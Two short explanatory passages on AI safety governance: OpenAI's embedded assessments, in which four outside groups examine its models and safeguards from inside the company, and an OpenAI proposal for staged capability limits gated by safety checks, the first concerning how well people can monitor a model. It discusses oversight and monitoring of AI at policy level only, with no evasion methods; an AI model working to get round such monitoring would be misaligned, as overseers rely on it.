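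A company that writes its own safety case has a commercial interest in the conclusion. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, began to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Such access should help outside evaluators notice when a company has tested only for the weaknesses it expected, though they still need the company's permission to get it.

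OpenAI has called for limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew and as people became more capable. At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but it hasn't said where the threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass.
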